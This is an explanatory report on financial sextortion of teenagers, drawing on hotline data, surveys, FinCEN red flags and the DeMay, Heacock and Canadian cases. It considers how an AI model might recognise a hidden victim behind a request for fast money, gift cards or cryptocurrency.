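# Recognizing hidden sextortion in teenagers' requests for fast money, gift cards or cryptocurrency

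## How financial sextortion works and why a victim may ask an AI assistant for money

Financial sextortion is a crime in which someone threatens to publish a real or faked sexual image of another person unless that person pays. Many victims are adults, but boys between 14 and 17 are especially vulnerable. The extortioner often works from another country and under a false name. A teenage victim may have only hours to find the money and may ask an AI assistant for ideas.

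In a constructed example, a 15-year-old asks an assistant on a weekday evening how to get $200 by tonight. The message gives the writer's age and says a job would take too long, but it mentions no image, threat or other person. The same message could come from a teenager who wants a concert ticket, one who owes a friend for a broken phone, or one whose nude photo is now held by somebody they met online that afternoon, who is demanding money by a deadline.

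### The order of events

In a notice to banks and other financial institutions, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2025) described how the crime usually unfolds. The extortioner first opens a fake account or takes over a real one, typically posing as an attractive person of the opposite sex and about the same age as the target. The extortioner tends to make contact through social media or an online game, and soon suggests moving to a private messaging or video app.

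Switching apps makes the crime harder for anyone else to notice. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC, 2026), which runs the US hotline for reports of child sexual exploitation, finds that many extortioners now switch sooner than they used to and often choose encrypted apps. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the receiver can read a message. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion* (2026) points out that social media companies cannot report what they do not see.

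Next the extortioner obtains an image, usually by asking for a nude photo or offering to exchange one. Some don't ask. In *Protecting Our Children Online Against the Evolving Offender*, testimony to a US Senate committee on NCMEC's behalf, Coffren (2025) explained that an extortioner can use AI to turn an ordinary photo from a teenager's social media page into a fake sexual image. A teenager can therefore face this threat without having sent anyone a photo. In the first half of 2025, members of the public sent NCMEC 75 reports of financial sextortion involving AI, compared with 23,593 reports of financial sextortion overall. However, the 75 exclude reports from companies, which file most reports.

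The threat follows quickly. Coffren described extortioners who send dozens of messages in less than an hour, start a countdown, or list details of the victim's friends and family to show who will receive the image. Some add that the victim will go to jail. The demand for money comes with the threat or straight after it. Extortioners usually want the money sent through a payment app such as Cash App or PayPal, but some ask for gift cards or cryptocurrency. Souras, NCMEC's chief legal officer, told a House subcommittee in March 2025 that the crime often moves fast and is sometimes over within hours. According to FinCEN's notice, it can be over within minutes in some cases.

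Teenagers rarely have much money, so the demand usually leads to a negotiation. FinCEN puts typical payments at $10 to $50 for minors and $500 to $2,500 for adults, and notes that some minors steal from relatives to pay. These ranges come from police and from banks' reports, and some cases fall well outside them. The teenager in FRONTLINE's *A Canadian Teen Was Blackmailed After Sending Nude Images* (2026), an investigation with the Associated Press, said he sent $500. The $200 in the constructed example would be high for a minor's payment but not implausible, and an opening demand can be much larger than what the victim eventually sends.

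Paying rarely stops the blackmail, so NCMEC advises young people to get help before they decide whether to pay. FinCEN reports that extortioners often keep demanding more after a first payment. The Canadian teenager remembers asking whether they were done now and being told "Not just yet." Other criminals sometimes then pose as recovery experts, lawyers or police officers and charge high fees to retrieve the image. A teenager who asks for fast money may therefore need it for a first payment, a later one, or a fee to one of these impostors.

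If the person asking is a sextortion victim, an assistant that lists quick ways to raise $200 helps them pay the blackmailer but does nothing to stop the blackmail.

### How many reports, and how many deaths

NCMEC received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, an average of 137 a day. FRONTLINE and the Associated Press reported in November that it had received more than 40,000 in 2026 by August. At that pace, the 2026 total would reach at least 60,000.

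The figure for 2024 is less settled. Coffren put it at more than 33,000 in December 2025, but NCMEC put it at more than 36,000 in a June 2026 release. The later number fits better with the 37 percent rise in daily reports that NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives for 2025. The *CyberTipline Report* also counts more than 80,000 reports of sextortion of every kind in 2025, including cases where the offender wants more images or sexual contact instead of money. News stories can easily confuse this total with the one for financial sextortion.

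None of these numbers is a count of victims. Most of the reports come from companies, and the REPORT Act, a US law of May 2024, requires online platforms to report the online enticement of children, a category that includes sextortion. Coffren credits the law with much of the recent growth in enticement reports, so it probably explains some of the growth in financial sextortion reports too. Encryption lowers the totals by hiding cases that companies would otherwise have to report. A teenager who tells nobody, and whose messages no company can read, is not counted. The reports do show that the crime is common and that the number of known cases is still rising.

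Some victims have killed themselves. FinCEN's notice cites Souras's testimony for a count of at least 36 teenagers since 2021. Souras said "over three dozen teenage boys," so FinCEN took the number 36 from a less precise phrase. Coffren said "more than three dozen" nine months later, and the *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives "at least three dozen" in the US. The wording hardly changed while reports rose by more than a third, so NCMEC seems to be giving a minimum rather than an updated count.

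Paul Raffile, a cybersecurity analyst, has a higher count of more than 60 deaths among people under 18 since the end of 2021, according to FRONTLINE. Much of the difference arises because Raffile counts deaths worldwide. He relies partly on contact with bereaved families. GASA's *Sextortion*, a summary of a conference talk, mentions cases from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. Raffile's count for the US alone stood at 38 teenage boys in December 2025, according to a New York Post story reposted by the advocacy group ACSOL. That is close to NCMEC's minimum, though the 38 may include victims of sadistic online groups, which NCMEC treats as a separate problem.

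Both counts are probably too low, because they include a death only if somebody has connected it with the threat, and the evidence is usually in private messages. Coffren told the Senate that there are likely more cases nobody has identified, and that most children victimized in this way had no known mental health condition or earlier suicidal thoughts. People in the US can call or text the suicide and crisis lifeline at 988, and extorted children and their families can get help from NCMEC at 1-800-THE-LOST.

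### Why the request may leave out the reason

Most of what researchers and police know about victims' silence concerns victims not telling parents, schools or the police. Applying this to AI assistants is an inference, though a reasonable one.

Shame is the most familiar reason. According to a fact sheet from NCJTC, a US criminal justice training center, many victims hesitate to tell a parent or anyone else, and offenders count on this and deliberately isolate them. The Canadian teenager in FRONTLINE's investigation had still not discussed the events with his family when he spoke to reporters after turning 18.

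Fear of punishment adds to the shame. According to ConnectSafely's *Parent's Guide to Teen Sextortion Scams*, some young people think they broke the law by sharing intimate images of themselves. The FBI tells them they did not. Extortioners encourage this mistaken belief, and one of the messages in Coffren's testimony combines a threat of jail with a warning about how the victim's parents will react. The Cyberbullying Research Center's *Sextortion and Teen Suicide* calls for ways for victims to tell someone about a threat without risking legal consequences or school discipline. A teenager who expects trouble from a parent or principal may well expect it from a chatbot too, and wonder who reads the conversation.

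The extortioner's orders also shape what the victim asks. FinCEN reports that extortioners increasingly tell victims to attach a harmless-looking note to a payment so that banks and police will not become suspicious. A victim who has followed such an order has a cover story ready and could repeat it to an assistant. Victims may also leave out the threat without meaning to deceive. The extortioner has set a sum, a method and a deadline, and a frightened 15-year-old may ask only about the part of the problem that seems solvable.

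A victim may also ask an AI assistant out of habit. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the survey, 68 percent said they had asked AI for advice, and about 82 percent had used it to look up information. A question about gift cards looks more like a request for information. The habit is weaker in the countries that extortioners target most often. In the US, Canada and the UK, only 20 percent of young people used AI daily, and nearly half had either never used it or used it no more than a few times in the past month.

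*Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports that more than a third of the young people surveyed in 11 countries by the Christian organization Young Life had an AI companion, and that most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives. Some victims might therefore tell an assistant everything, but they may not be typical. Financial sextortion mostly hits younger boys, while a RAND study of young Americans found that asking chatbots for mental health advice was more common among females than males and among 18-to-21-year-olds than younger teenagers (The Washington Times, 2026). None of these surveys asked about extortion, so they show that a victim could plausibly turn to an assistant, but not how many do.

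Not all victims keep silent. Among public reports of sextortion where NCMEC knew who had filed, 94 percent came from the child or a parent, and most of those came from the child. These reports include only victims who spoke up or whose parents found out, but they suggest that some extorted teenagers will say what is happening once they know of somewhere safe to say it. Glen Pounder, who spent three decades in law enforcement and is now Scouting America's chief safeguarding officer, writes in *What Sextortion Offenders Hope Young People Never Hear* (2026) that once a young person tells a trusted adult, "the offender is no longer in control." That is a practitioner's judgment, not a measured effect, but it is consistent with advice from NCMEC and FinCEN to get help before sending money.

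### What an assistant has to go on

The assistant in the constructed example has the text of one message. Depending on the service, it may also have an age that the user entered, an estimate of the user's age, and a record of earlier conversations. If that record showed that the same account had asked an hour earlier whether a person can really send a photo to all of someone's followers, the question about $200 would suggest sextortion much more strongly.

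The threat arrives in another app, and the assistant does not see it unless the teenager describes it or uploads a screenshot. It also does not see any payment or learn afterward whether the teenager made one. In a typed conversation, it cannot see the teenager's face, where a parent might notice that something is badly wrong. The payment app has the transfer and perhaps a note attached to it, and the messaging company may have the threats if encryption does not hide them. The assistant has one advantage over a bank that examines a transfer after the fact, because it is already talking with the teenager, often before any money has moved, and can ask a question or offer information.

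How an assistant should respond depends partly on how likely extortion is. A sign of extortion is a feature of a request that is more common among extorted teenagers than among others. A deadline of "tonight" could be a sign, but it isn't proof, because many teenagers want money quickly for ordinary reasons. A feature that is equally common in both groups is not a sign, even if it looks alarming.

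An assistant can raise a false alarm by suspecting extortion when a 15-year-old only wants a concert ticket, or miss a victim by suggesting that a blackmailed teenager sell old video games. The more readily it treats hurried requests as suspicious, the fewer victims it will miss and the more false alarms it will raise.

The base rate is the share of all similar requests, with or without warning signs, that come from extorted teenagers. A deadline in a request justifies much stronger suspicion if one in twenty such requests comes from a victim than if one in twenty thousand does. The base rate cannot be calculated from NCMEC's totals because they count reports of a crime, not requests from teenagers who needed $200 for something else.

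## Three extorted teenagers: what happened between the threat and the payment

A Canadian boy paid his extortioner several times, survived, and later described the extortion to reporters. Jordan DeMay of Michigan and Elijah Heacock of Kentucky died by suicide, so we know their cases mainly from their phones, court records and families. None of the three is known to have made a request to an AI assistant, but their cases show what a victim would be dealing with when asking for money.

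### The Canadian teenager: 11 days of demands

The Canadian was 15 when an account named "Ava" followed him on TikTok, according to *Yahoo boy poses as woman to blackmail, extort Canadian teenager* (Ogunsemore, 2026), a Nigerian newspaper's summary of the FRONTLINE and Associated Press investigation. The account was run by a student in Lagos in his early twenties, whom the reporters call Ayomide. He moved the chat to an encrypted app and persuaded the boy to send an intimate photo. Then he threatened to send it to the boy's family, friends and boss.

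The boy paid US$500, hoping to end the demands, but they continued. He told the reporters that he lost a total of close to $2,000, while Ayomide said he received only a few hundred. Both accounts could be true, because middlemen may have taken a share, as they did in DeMay's case. NigerianEye's *How Nigerian student reportedly blackmailed Canadian teen with unclad photos* (2026) adds that Ayomide said he asked again because he needed the money. If so, any payment was unlikely to end the demands.

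Neither article mentions a deadline or the size of the first demand, but Ayomide sent more than 100 WhatsApp messages over 11 days, including a threat to post the photo and disappoint the boy's mother. The boy eventually stopped replying. Ayomide says he never released the photo.

The boy told nobody in his family, but they might have noticed that his phone kept buzzing or that money was missing. They might also have found gift cards, which Ayomide usually collected, although Ogunsemore does not say that this victim bought any. WhatsApp could not read the encrypted messages. An assistant could have received several requests for money during those 11 days, and a second or third would have revealed more than the first.

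### Jordan DeMay: two hours and 20 minutes

DeMay's case moved much faster. ESPN's *The predatory web of sextortion increasingly ensnares young athletes* reconstructs the night from court records, police reports and earlier news stories. On the evening of March 24, 2022, the 17-year-old received an Instagram message from someone posing as a college student. He answered at 10:19 p.m., and the two chatted for nearly two hours before the conversation turned sexual. DeMay said more than once that the other person might be fake. He sent a photo some time after midnight.

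The demand came almost at once. The messages in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2022) begin at 1:23 a.m. Michigan time, with a threat to send the photo to everyone DeMay knew and an order to pay "right now." DeMay asked how much, and the extorter answered $1,000.

DeMay had $355, most of it earned at McDonald's. He sent the extortioners $300 he had saved for a car payment, according to *These teenage boys were blackmailed online* (Hale, 2025). They then demanded $800 more, ESPN reports. DeMay sent a screenshot to show how little he had left and offered his last $55. They refused the money and began counting down to the photo's release. At 3:38 a.m. they sent the photo to his girlfriend, who was asleep across town. The last exchange in the indictment begins at 3:43, two hours and 20 minutes after the first demand, and DeMay died within minutes.

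The $800 is less certain than the other figures. After the $300, the indictment mentions only further threats. It records an $800 demand that the same account made that night to a 21-year-old in Wisconsin. ESPN may have mixed up the two victims, or the extortioners may have demanded the same amount from both. The Wisconsin man replied that he didn't have that much money. He had $50 in a payment app and $100 in cash, and the extortioners threatened him again the next day.

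DeMay told the extortioners that he wanted to die, but he told nobody else what was happening. His father, stepmother and two stepsisters were asleep upstairs. His father had last seen him happily packing for a family trip to Florida, and his mother had recently spoken to him by video while he shopped for the trip. Neither had any reason to worry. Shortly before he died, DeMay texted his girlfriend and his mother without mentioning the threat.

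Two companies had more information than his parents did. A payment app had a record of a 17-year-old sending most of his money to a stranger in the middle of the night. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Michigan, traced the $300 to a man in Georgia, who turned part of it into bitcoin and sent it on (*Five U.S.-Based Defendants Charged With Money-Laundering Conspiracy*, 2024). Instagram had the conversation. When a detective obtained an emergency order, its parent company, Meta, handed over more than 700 pages of chats between the fake account and over 100 others. The detective told ESPN that the wording was "almost the exact same text" each time. Because the extortioners worked from a script, their victims faced similar demands and could make similar requests for help in meeting them.

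Prosecutors charged three Nigerian men. The brothers Samuel and Samson Ogoshi pleaded guilty to conspiracy to sexually exploit minors, and in September 2024 a federal judge sentenced each to 17 and a half years in prison. They had more than 100 victims, including at least 11 minors, according to *Ogoshi Brothers Sentenced To Lengthy Prison Terms In Sextortion Scheme*, a release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Michigan. The third man, Ezekiel Robert, was still fighting extradition when ESPN published its story. ESPN identifies Robert as the man who typed the threats to DeMay, but the indictment attributes them to Samuel Ogoshi. Five American men later pleaded guilty to helping launder the money.

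### Elijah Heacock: a photo he never took

Heacock, a 16-year-old from Kentucky, died in February 2025. CBS News' *A teen died after being blackmailed with A.I.-generated nudes* reports that he received a threatening text with an AI-generated nude image of himself. The sender wanted $3,000 to keep it from his friends and family. According to ESPN, the extortionists had used AI to alter a clothed picture of him.

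Much less is public about Elijah's last hours than about DeMay's. CBS News reports that he died shortly after the message arrived, but does not mention a deadline, whether he paid anything, or how much money he had. His parents learned of the threat only when they found the messages on his phone, and they had never heard of sextortion before the investigation into his death. His father, too, had seen no warning, and said Elijah "wasn't depressed, he wasn't sad, he wasn't angry."

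If an assistant had asked Heacock whether he had sent somebody a photo, he could have truthfully answered no, and the assistant might have dropped the subject. Asking whether anyone was threatening to share a picture of him, real or fake, would have covered both his situation and DeMay's.

### Signs that could show up in a request

The table sets out what the published accounts establish about each case.

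| | Canadian teenager | Jordan DeMay | Elijah Heacock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Time under threat | About 11 days | 2 hours 20 minutes | Unclear, but short |
| First demand | Unclear | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Amount paid | $500 at first, nearly $2,000 in all by his account | $300 | Unclear |
| Deadline | Unclear | "Right now," then countdowns | Unclear |
| Money available | Unclear, though he had a job | $355 | Unclear |
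| Whom he told | Nobody in his family | Nobody | Not his parents |

In DeMay's and Heacock's cases, the extortioner set the sum. DeMay had to ask what it was, and it was unrelated to anything he wanted to buy. A teenager in that position can tell an assistant exactly how much he needs but may avoid explaining why. He might also ask for less than the demand if he already has some of the money. DeMay was $645 short of the first $1,000. A fixed sum is weak evidence on its own, since concert tickets and phone repairs have fixed prices too.

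Urgency is a stronger sign, but the timescale varies. Hale describes Braden Markus, a 15-year-old from Ohio who died less than 30 minutes after an extortioner first contacted him. He had almost no time to ask anyone for anything. James Woods, 17, also from Ohio, received more than 200 messages in 19 hours. The Canadian's ordeal lasted 11 days. An assistant that looked only for same-day deadlines might have recognized DeMay's situation but missed the Canadian's for most of those 11 days.

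Victims also bargain with whatever they have. DeMay sent $300 and then offered $55. Ryan Last, a 17-year-old from California who died in 2022, paid $150, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Details Cross-Border Sextortion Cases Tied to U.S. Child Deaths* (2026). A teenager who is bargaining might ask an assistant whether sending part of the money will get him more time, or the amount he asks for might shrink as he works out what he can raise. Some innocent debts look like this too, because a friend owed $200 for a broken phone may well accept $50 now.

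A new demand soon after a payment is harder to explain innocently. A shop does not usually take a customer's $300 and then ask for $800 more. If a teenager says he has already paid and the other person wants more, something is probably wrong, although it could be another scam or bullying at school rather than sextortion. The assistant would know about the earlier payment only if the teenager mentioned it.

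All three boys kept the threat from their parents. A request for money might include the condition that the parents must not find out. Many teenagers would say the same about a purchase their parents disapprove of, so the condition is weak evidence of sextortion unless other signs are present. Victims have even more reason to stay silent than DeMay's girlfriend, who had done nothing wrong and still found it hard to tell her own parents about the photo the day he died. She told ESPN that it was embarrassing and that she did not want them to think badly of him.

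Realizing that the girl is fake doesn't help the victim much either. DeMay had raised the possibility before he sent anything, and the Canadian no longer believed in "Ava" once the threats began, but in both cases the extortioner still had a real photo. An assistant that only warns a victim about a possible scam may be telling him something he already knows, when he needs a way to deal with the threat.

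Telling someone can bring relief quickly. Hale reports that a 17-year-old in Colorado told his grandmother about the threat. She urged him to go to his parents and helped him work out how to explain it. He "immediately relaxed" when he saw that his father supported him. His family learned of the threat because he chose to speak. Melissa Stroebel of Thorn, a nonprofit that works on child safety online, told Hale that parents cannot count on noticing a change in their child soon enough.

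An assistant can't promise that the image will stay private. DeMay's father told ESPN that extortioners will move on if a victim stops engaging, and the Canadian's experience fits that. But DeMay's extortioners sent his photo to his girlfriend after he had paid and told them he was nearly out of money.

### Why these cases became public

These cases are not a fair sample of financial sextortion. ESPN points out that police would have had no grounds to investigate DeMay's death if the extortioners had not contacted his girlfriend. He had deleted the messages, and his phone was locked. Markus's parents needed ten months to get into his phone and find out why he had died. The Canadian's story came out because Ayomide showed reporters chats from some of his successful scams, a selection that favors victims who paid.

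Public accounts probably overstate how much victims pay and how quickly the worst harm follows. DeMay's $300 and the Canadian's $500 are far above the $10 to $50 that FinCEN considers typical for minors. A boy who lost $25 and blocked the account, or who told a parent the same evening, would rarely appear in court records or a national news story. But he might well have asked an assistant for help getting the $25, and that request would have looked much more ordinary than one for $1,000.

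The three cases also cannot show how common the same features are among teenagers who are not being extorted. Repeated demands look like a good sign of extortion because they seem unusual in ordinary requests, but these cases provide no evidence about ordinary requests.

It is also uncertain whether any of these boys would have turned to an assistant. DeMay died eight months before ChatGPT was released. The other two cases came later, when a teenager could easily ask a chatbot.

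## What hotline reports and surveys show about speed, payment and secrecy

Court records and news stories overrepresent the worst cases. Hotline reports and surveys cover far more victims, but their findings differ on who those victims are, partly because they often count every kind of sextortion, including threats made to get more images or to stop a girlfriend from leaving. In this section, "sextortion" includes all of these kinds unless the word "financial" comes before it.

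### Where the figures come from

The largest study of hotline reports is *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024), by the nonprofit Thorn with NCMEC. It covers all the reports NCMEC received in a two-week window every three months from August 2020 to August 2023, more than 15 million. To find the sextortion cases, the researchers started with reports NCMEC's analysts had already labeled, used machine learning to flag more candidates, and checked those by hand. For 2022 this produced 4,366 sextortion reports, of which NCMEC's analysts had labeled only 44 percent. The researchers then coded the reports by hand for tactics, apps, payment methods and amounts.

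The coders had only the text of the reports, not the attached screenshots, so they could record a threat or a payment only if somebody had written it down. Some companies send long chat excerpts, and others send a sentence or two. Most of the percentages therefore describe only the reports that included a given detail. A victim who complained to several apps may also appear more than once. The percentages describe the crime as it was from 2020 to 2023.

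Thorn's other source is an online survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the US, conducted in September and October 2024 and published as *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025). Thorn recruited those under 18 through their parents or other caregivers, who had to consent, and weighted the answers to match the US population. The survey asked respondents whether anyone had ever threatened to share a sexual image of them, real or fake, to make them do something. Respondents over 18 answered only about their childhood. In all, 285 people said yes.

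### Payment methods and sums

In the hotline reports, Cash App made up 25.7 percent of all mentions of a payment method and gift cards 25.6 percent. PayPal followed with 17.8 percent, Venmo with 9.4, Zelle with 7.5 and Apple Pay with 4.8. Together the five payment apps account for about 65 percent. Cryptocurrency made up 2.9 percent. These are shares of mentions, not of victims, because one report can name several methods. Thorn suggests that extortioners may favor gift cards because minors can get them without an adult's access to cash.

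Adults seem to pay somewhat differently. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection analyzed Reddit posts by sextortion victims, most of them adults, and found that PayPal came up most often, according to GASA's *Teen Sextortion Victim Payments*. Wire transfers and cryptocurrency were also more common in those posts than in the reports about minors.

The survey's answers are more recent but far fewer. Sixty respondents said the extortioner had wanted money. Of these, 79 percent named a payment app, 23 percent gift cards and 20 percent cryptocurrency (they could choose more than one). Thorn describes these as the ways victims transferred the money, but the question was how the extortioner wanted to receive it. Only 7 percent of all 285 victims, or about 20 people, said they had paid.

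The figure for cryptocurrency is much higher than in the hotline reports. The difference could reflect a change since 2023, but the higher figure is based on about 12 people, and the two samples differ in other ways. Even so, the older, lower figure is not a good reason to assume that a teenager's question about buying bitcoin is unrelated to sextortion. Another 9 percent, about five people, said the extortioner wanted gaming currency such as Robux, which is a very ordinary thing for a 13-year-old to ask about.

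In the hotline study, the median demand was $390 and the median payment was $100, counting the largest figure in each case. FinCEN gives a lower typical range for minors, $10 to $50. Thorn's use of the largest figure may explain part of the gap, and victims who lose more may also be more likely to mention the amount. The constructed request for $200 falls between the two medians.

Only 8.9 percent of the hotline reports include any information about the effect on the victim. Of those, 38 percent mention a payment, and 27 percent of the victims who mentioned paying described further demands. The 27 percent figure is probably too low, since a victim who files a report an hour after paying may not have received the next demand yet.

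### Threats and deadlines

The most common pressure tactic in the hotline reports was exaggerating the consequences. In 38 percent of reports with chat logs, the extortioner claimed that the image would go viral, get the victim expelled or otherwise ruin the victim's life. A teenager who has just read such a threat might ask an assistant whether a school can expel someone over a photo, which would be a clearer sign of sextortion than a request for money.

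Extortioners followed through much less often than they threatened to. Of the 1,837 hotline reports that named an app where the extortioner threatened to post the image, only 102 included confirmation that it had been shared. Some victims may not have known, or may have reported too early to find out. In the survey, 6 percent of victims who knew the extortioner only online said the person had distributed the image or personal information about them, compared with 24 percent of victims who knew the extortioner in person.

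Coders found a countdown or fixed deadline in only 6.6 percent of the reports with chat logs, and a demand to stay in constant contact in 8.2 percent. The true shares must be higher, because many logs are short excerpts and some extortioners give instructions on video calls. An order to pay "right now," like the one Jordan DeMay received, creates urgency without setting a deadline.

### How soon the threat comes

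Thorn (2024) wrote in its announcement of the hotline study that threats often start within hours of first contact, but gave no percentage. The survey instead measured how long the extortioner had an image before making threats. Of the 124 victims who were asked this because they had knowingly shared an image, 17 percent said a day or less and 37 percent said a week or less.

Among the 56 victims in this group who knew the extortioner only online, 29 percent received a threat within a day, compared with 7 percent of those who knew the person offline. Thorn did not report the timing separately for financial sextortion, but the share may well be higher than 29 percent in those cases, because someone who sends the same script to many boys has little reason to wait.

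Roughly a quarter of victims with an online-only extortioner either were first threatened after more than a month or could not say how long it took. If a teenager tells an assistant about a girl he has been messaging for six weeks, that person could still be an extortioner.

### Whom victims tell

Thorn reports that 16 percent of the victims in its survey never disclosed what had happened. This understates how many kept it secret, because it includes only those who took none of the actions on Thorn's list or just ignored the threat. It leaves out victims who blocked the extortioner and told nobody, and blocking was the most common response, at 44 percent.

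A better measure is the share of victims who turned to somebody offline, such as a parent, a friend, their school or the police. That share was 47 percent, so about half did not. Twelve percent of all victims told someone they knew only online, including some who told nobody offline. Wolak (2018), a study from before the current wave of financial sextortion, similarly found that half of incidents went undisclosed.

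Among victims, 23 percent told a parent or other trusted relative, 17 percent told an offline friend, and 14 percent told the police. Victims who knew their extortioner only online were less likely to tell their families, at 19 percent. Their situation is the closest match to typical financial sextortion. If the figure holds for financial cases, about four in five of those victims have not told their families, who could help them find an alternative to paying.

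Only 1 percent of victims said they had looked for advice online, but that figure may understate how many would now consult a chatbot, because habits have changed since 2024. According to Thorn's *2025 youth perspectives on online safety* (2026), many young people now use AI chatbots and companions for support or advice after a sexual interaction online, which in Thorn's definition includes sextortion. This is the most direct evidence so far that some victims go to an assistant, although asking for support is different from asking how to raise $200. The same research found preteens less likely than in past years to disclose such an experience or get help in person, often because they feared shame and judgment.

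### Who the victims are

The familiar profile of the victim as a teenage boy comes mainly from the hotline study. Where NCMEC's records gave both age and sex, 90 percent of the minors were boys aged 14 to 17. This was a recent change. In NCMEC's reports from 2013 to 2016, 78 percent of the victims were girls, and only 7 percent of the extortioners wanted money.

The survey shows that the older kind of sextortion persists. In it, 19 percent of boys and 21 percent of girls aged 13 to 17 had experienced sextortion, a difference too small to mean much. The demands differed far more, as shown by these answers from victims of all ages, who could name more than one demand.

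| What the extortioner wanted | All victims | Men and boys | Women and girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sexual images | 39% | 29% | 43% |
| To meet in person | 31% | 24% | 39% |
| To stay in or return to a relationship | 25% | 23% | 21% |
| Money | 22% | 36% | 13% |
| Number of victims | 285 | 105 | 161 |

Money was the most common demand on men and boys, though most male victims did not report a demand for money. Women and girls reported demands for images and meetings much more often than demands for money. Still, about 21 of the 161 female victims (13 percent) reported a demand for money, compared with about 38 men and boys, so roughly a third of the survey's financial victims were female. These numbers are small, and Thorn's weighting makes them approximate, but they suggest that an assistant should consider sextortion when the user is a girl as well as when the user is a boy.

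About one in six victims said they were 12 or younger when it first happened. Among teenagers, 36 percent of LGBTQ+ respondents had experienced sextortion, compared with 18 percent of others, though the 36 percent figure comes from only 77 people.

More than a third of victims knew the extortioner offline, usually as a current or former partner or someone from school. By the same rough arithmetic, at least a quarter of the demands for money came from someone the victim knew offline. An assistant that asked only about people the user had met online would miss these victims. Some of them could also be in physical danger, because 9 percent of victims who knew the extortioner offline said the person had carried out a threat of intimidation or harm.

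Many victims had not sent a photo to the extortioner. In the survey, 44 percent said they had knowingly shared the image. Others described secret screenshots, hacked accounts or a picture of somebody else, and 13 percent said the extortioner had used AI to make a fake nude. Images that victims had not shared themselves were less common in the hotline reports. Of the reports that explained how the extortioner got the image, about 17 percent involved hacking or fake images, and most of the fakes were photos of another person.

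### How common sextortion is among students

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who direct the Cyberbullying Research Center, have asked US students similar questions about sextortion since 2016. They define it as a threat to spread explicit, intimate or embarrassing sexual images without consent, usually to obtain more images, sexual acts, money or something else. They report that 5 percent of middle and high school students had experienced it in 2016 and 5.3 percent in 2019. In May 2025, 15.4 percent of about 3,500 teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they had ever experienced it, not just in the past year (FRONTLINE gives the figure as "nearly 15%").

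The 2025 sample used quotas to resemble the US population in age, gender and other characteristics, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. Galoustian (2026) reports in *Study Finds Teen ‘Sexting’ Surge, Warns of Sextortion, Privacy Risks*, a university release about the same survey, that 23.9 percent of the teenagers had sent a sexual image and 49.6 percent of those later experienced sextortion. These figures imply that about 12 percent of the whole sample sent an image and later became victims. Another 3 or 4 percent apparently became victims without having sent anything.

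Patchin and Hinduja also found that victims were nine times as likely as other teenagers to have seriously thought about suicide, and more than 19 times as likely to have attempted it. A survey taken at one point in time cannot show how much of these differences sextortion caused. FRONTLINE mistakenly gives the nine-times figure for attempts.

The share of young people reporting sextortion in Thorn's own surveys rose even more steeply, from 6 percent of minors in 2023 to 20 percent of teenagers in 2024. Thorn attributes the jump partly to chance, the placement of the question in each survey, and real growth. The 2023 survey also included children as young as 9, who had less time to become victims. A looser definition is a less likely explanation, because *Prevalence of Online Sexual Offenses Against Children in the US* (Finkelhor, Turner and Colburn, 2022) also relied on a single question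 about threatened sharing, and Thorn puts the results of such earlier surveys at 3.5 to 5 percent. The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Why the figures differ, and what they leave out

Companies filed 85 percent of the sextortion reports in Thorn's study, and Instagram alone filed more than half of those. Companies can recognize a scripted threat from a stranger relatively easily, but a threat that a girl's boyfriend sends by text message is more likely to be reported to a school or the local police, if it is reported at all. NCMEC was also looking for financial cases in particular, so Thorn warns that its data may undercount other kinds of sextortion.

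Surveys reach victims who never reported anything, but a teenager may not want to answer honestly when a parent has arranged the interview. Questions about whether something has ever happened also group a threat from last night with one from four years ago.

For the same reason, an assistant cannot use a survey rate as its base rate. If a fifth of teenagers have experienced sextortion at some point, far fewer are under threat on any given evening, and fewer still face a demand for money. Teenagers facing such a demand may ask about money much more often than their classmates, or may be too frightened to ask anyone.

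The hotline figures cannot show how likely it is that a teenager asking about gift cards is being extorted, because every report in them concerns extortion. They show that gift cards come up often when a teenager is being extorted, but not how many other teenagers ask about them for ordinary reasons, such as a cousin's birthday.

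## The US Treasury's warning signs, and what happens when banks and shops act on them

Banks and payment apps can notice sextortion from how money moves, without seeing the threats. On September 8, 2025, FinCEN gave US financial institutions a list of red flags for sextortion, based on banks' reports of suspicious activity, police information and public reporting. Five describe victims' accounts, and another five describe the accounts of money mules, who pass on criminal money, knowingly or not.

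FinCEN wrote the list for staff who can look up a customer's past payments and often the recipient's account, whereas an AI assistant has only the user's question. The teenagers' questions below are invented examples based on the red flags and do not come from the notice.

FinCEN's notice tells institutions that no single red flag is conclusive and that they should consider what is normal for the customer and whether several related red flags appear together. This rule matters even more for an assistant, which seldom knows how a teenager usually spends money. FinCEN gives no figures on how often the same patterns appear in innocent accounts.

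### Payment apps

A victim who pays through an app needs only the recipient's phone number or email address, which the extortioner supplies. The recipient is often a money mule, who can pass the money on before anybody complains. Teenagers can get access to these apps fairly easily. GASA reports that Cash App lets 13-to-17-year-olds use an account sponsored by an adult, that Venmo introduced teen accounts in 2023, and that teenagers can use Zelle through a bank account they share with a parent. Most of these apps have no strong default controls against paying strangers.

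The victim has little chance of getting the money back. GAO's *Payment Scams* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, explains that federal law generally does not require institutions to refund customers who were tricked into authorizing a payment. Teenagers who pay under threat also send the money themselves, so the same rule probably applies to them.

Small payments attract little attention. *In stopping sextortion attacks against minors, banks have role to play* puts the threshold for reporting suspicious activity at $5,000, far above the $10 to $50 that FinCEN considers typical for minors. The article quotes advice that banks "should treat $100 for a minor like $10,000." An assistant should not find a small sum reassuring either. A teenager who needs $30 tonight is closer to FinCEN's typical case than one who needs $1,000, but could also want the money for a used game or a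 share of a friend's birthday dinner.

Three of the five victim red flags concern ordinary payments through these apps. One is several payments in a short time to a country that FinCEN associates with sextortion, especially if the customer has no known connection to that country. A teenager might ask how to get money to somebody in Ivory Coast tonight, or why an app rejects a foreign phone number. He might also have an innocent reason for asking such questions, such as sending money to a grandmother in the Philippines or buying a game item from a player in Kenya.

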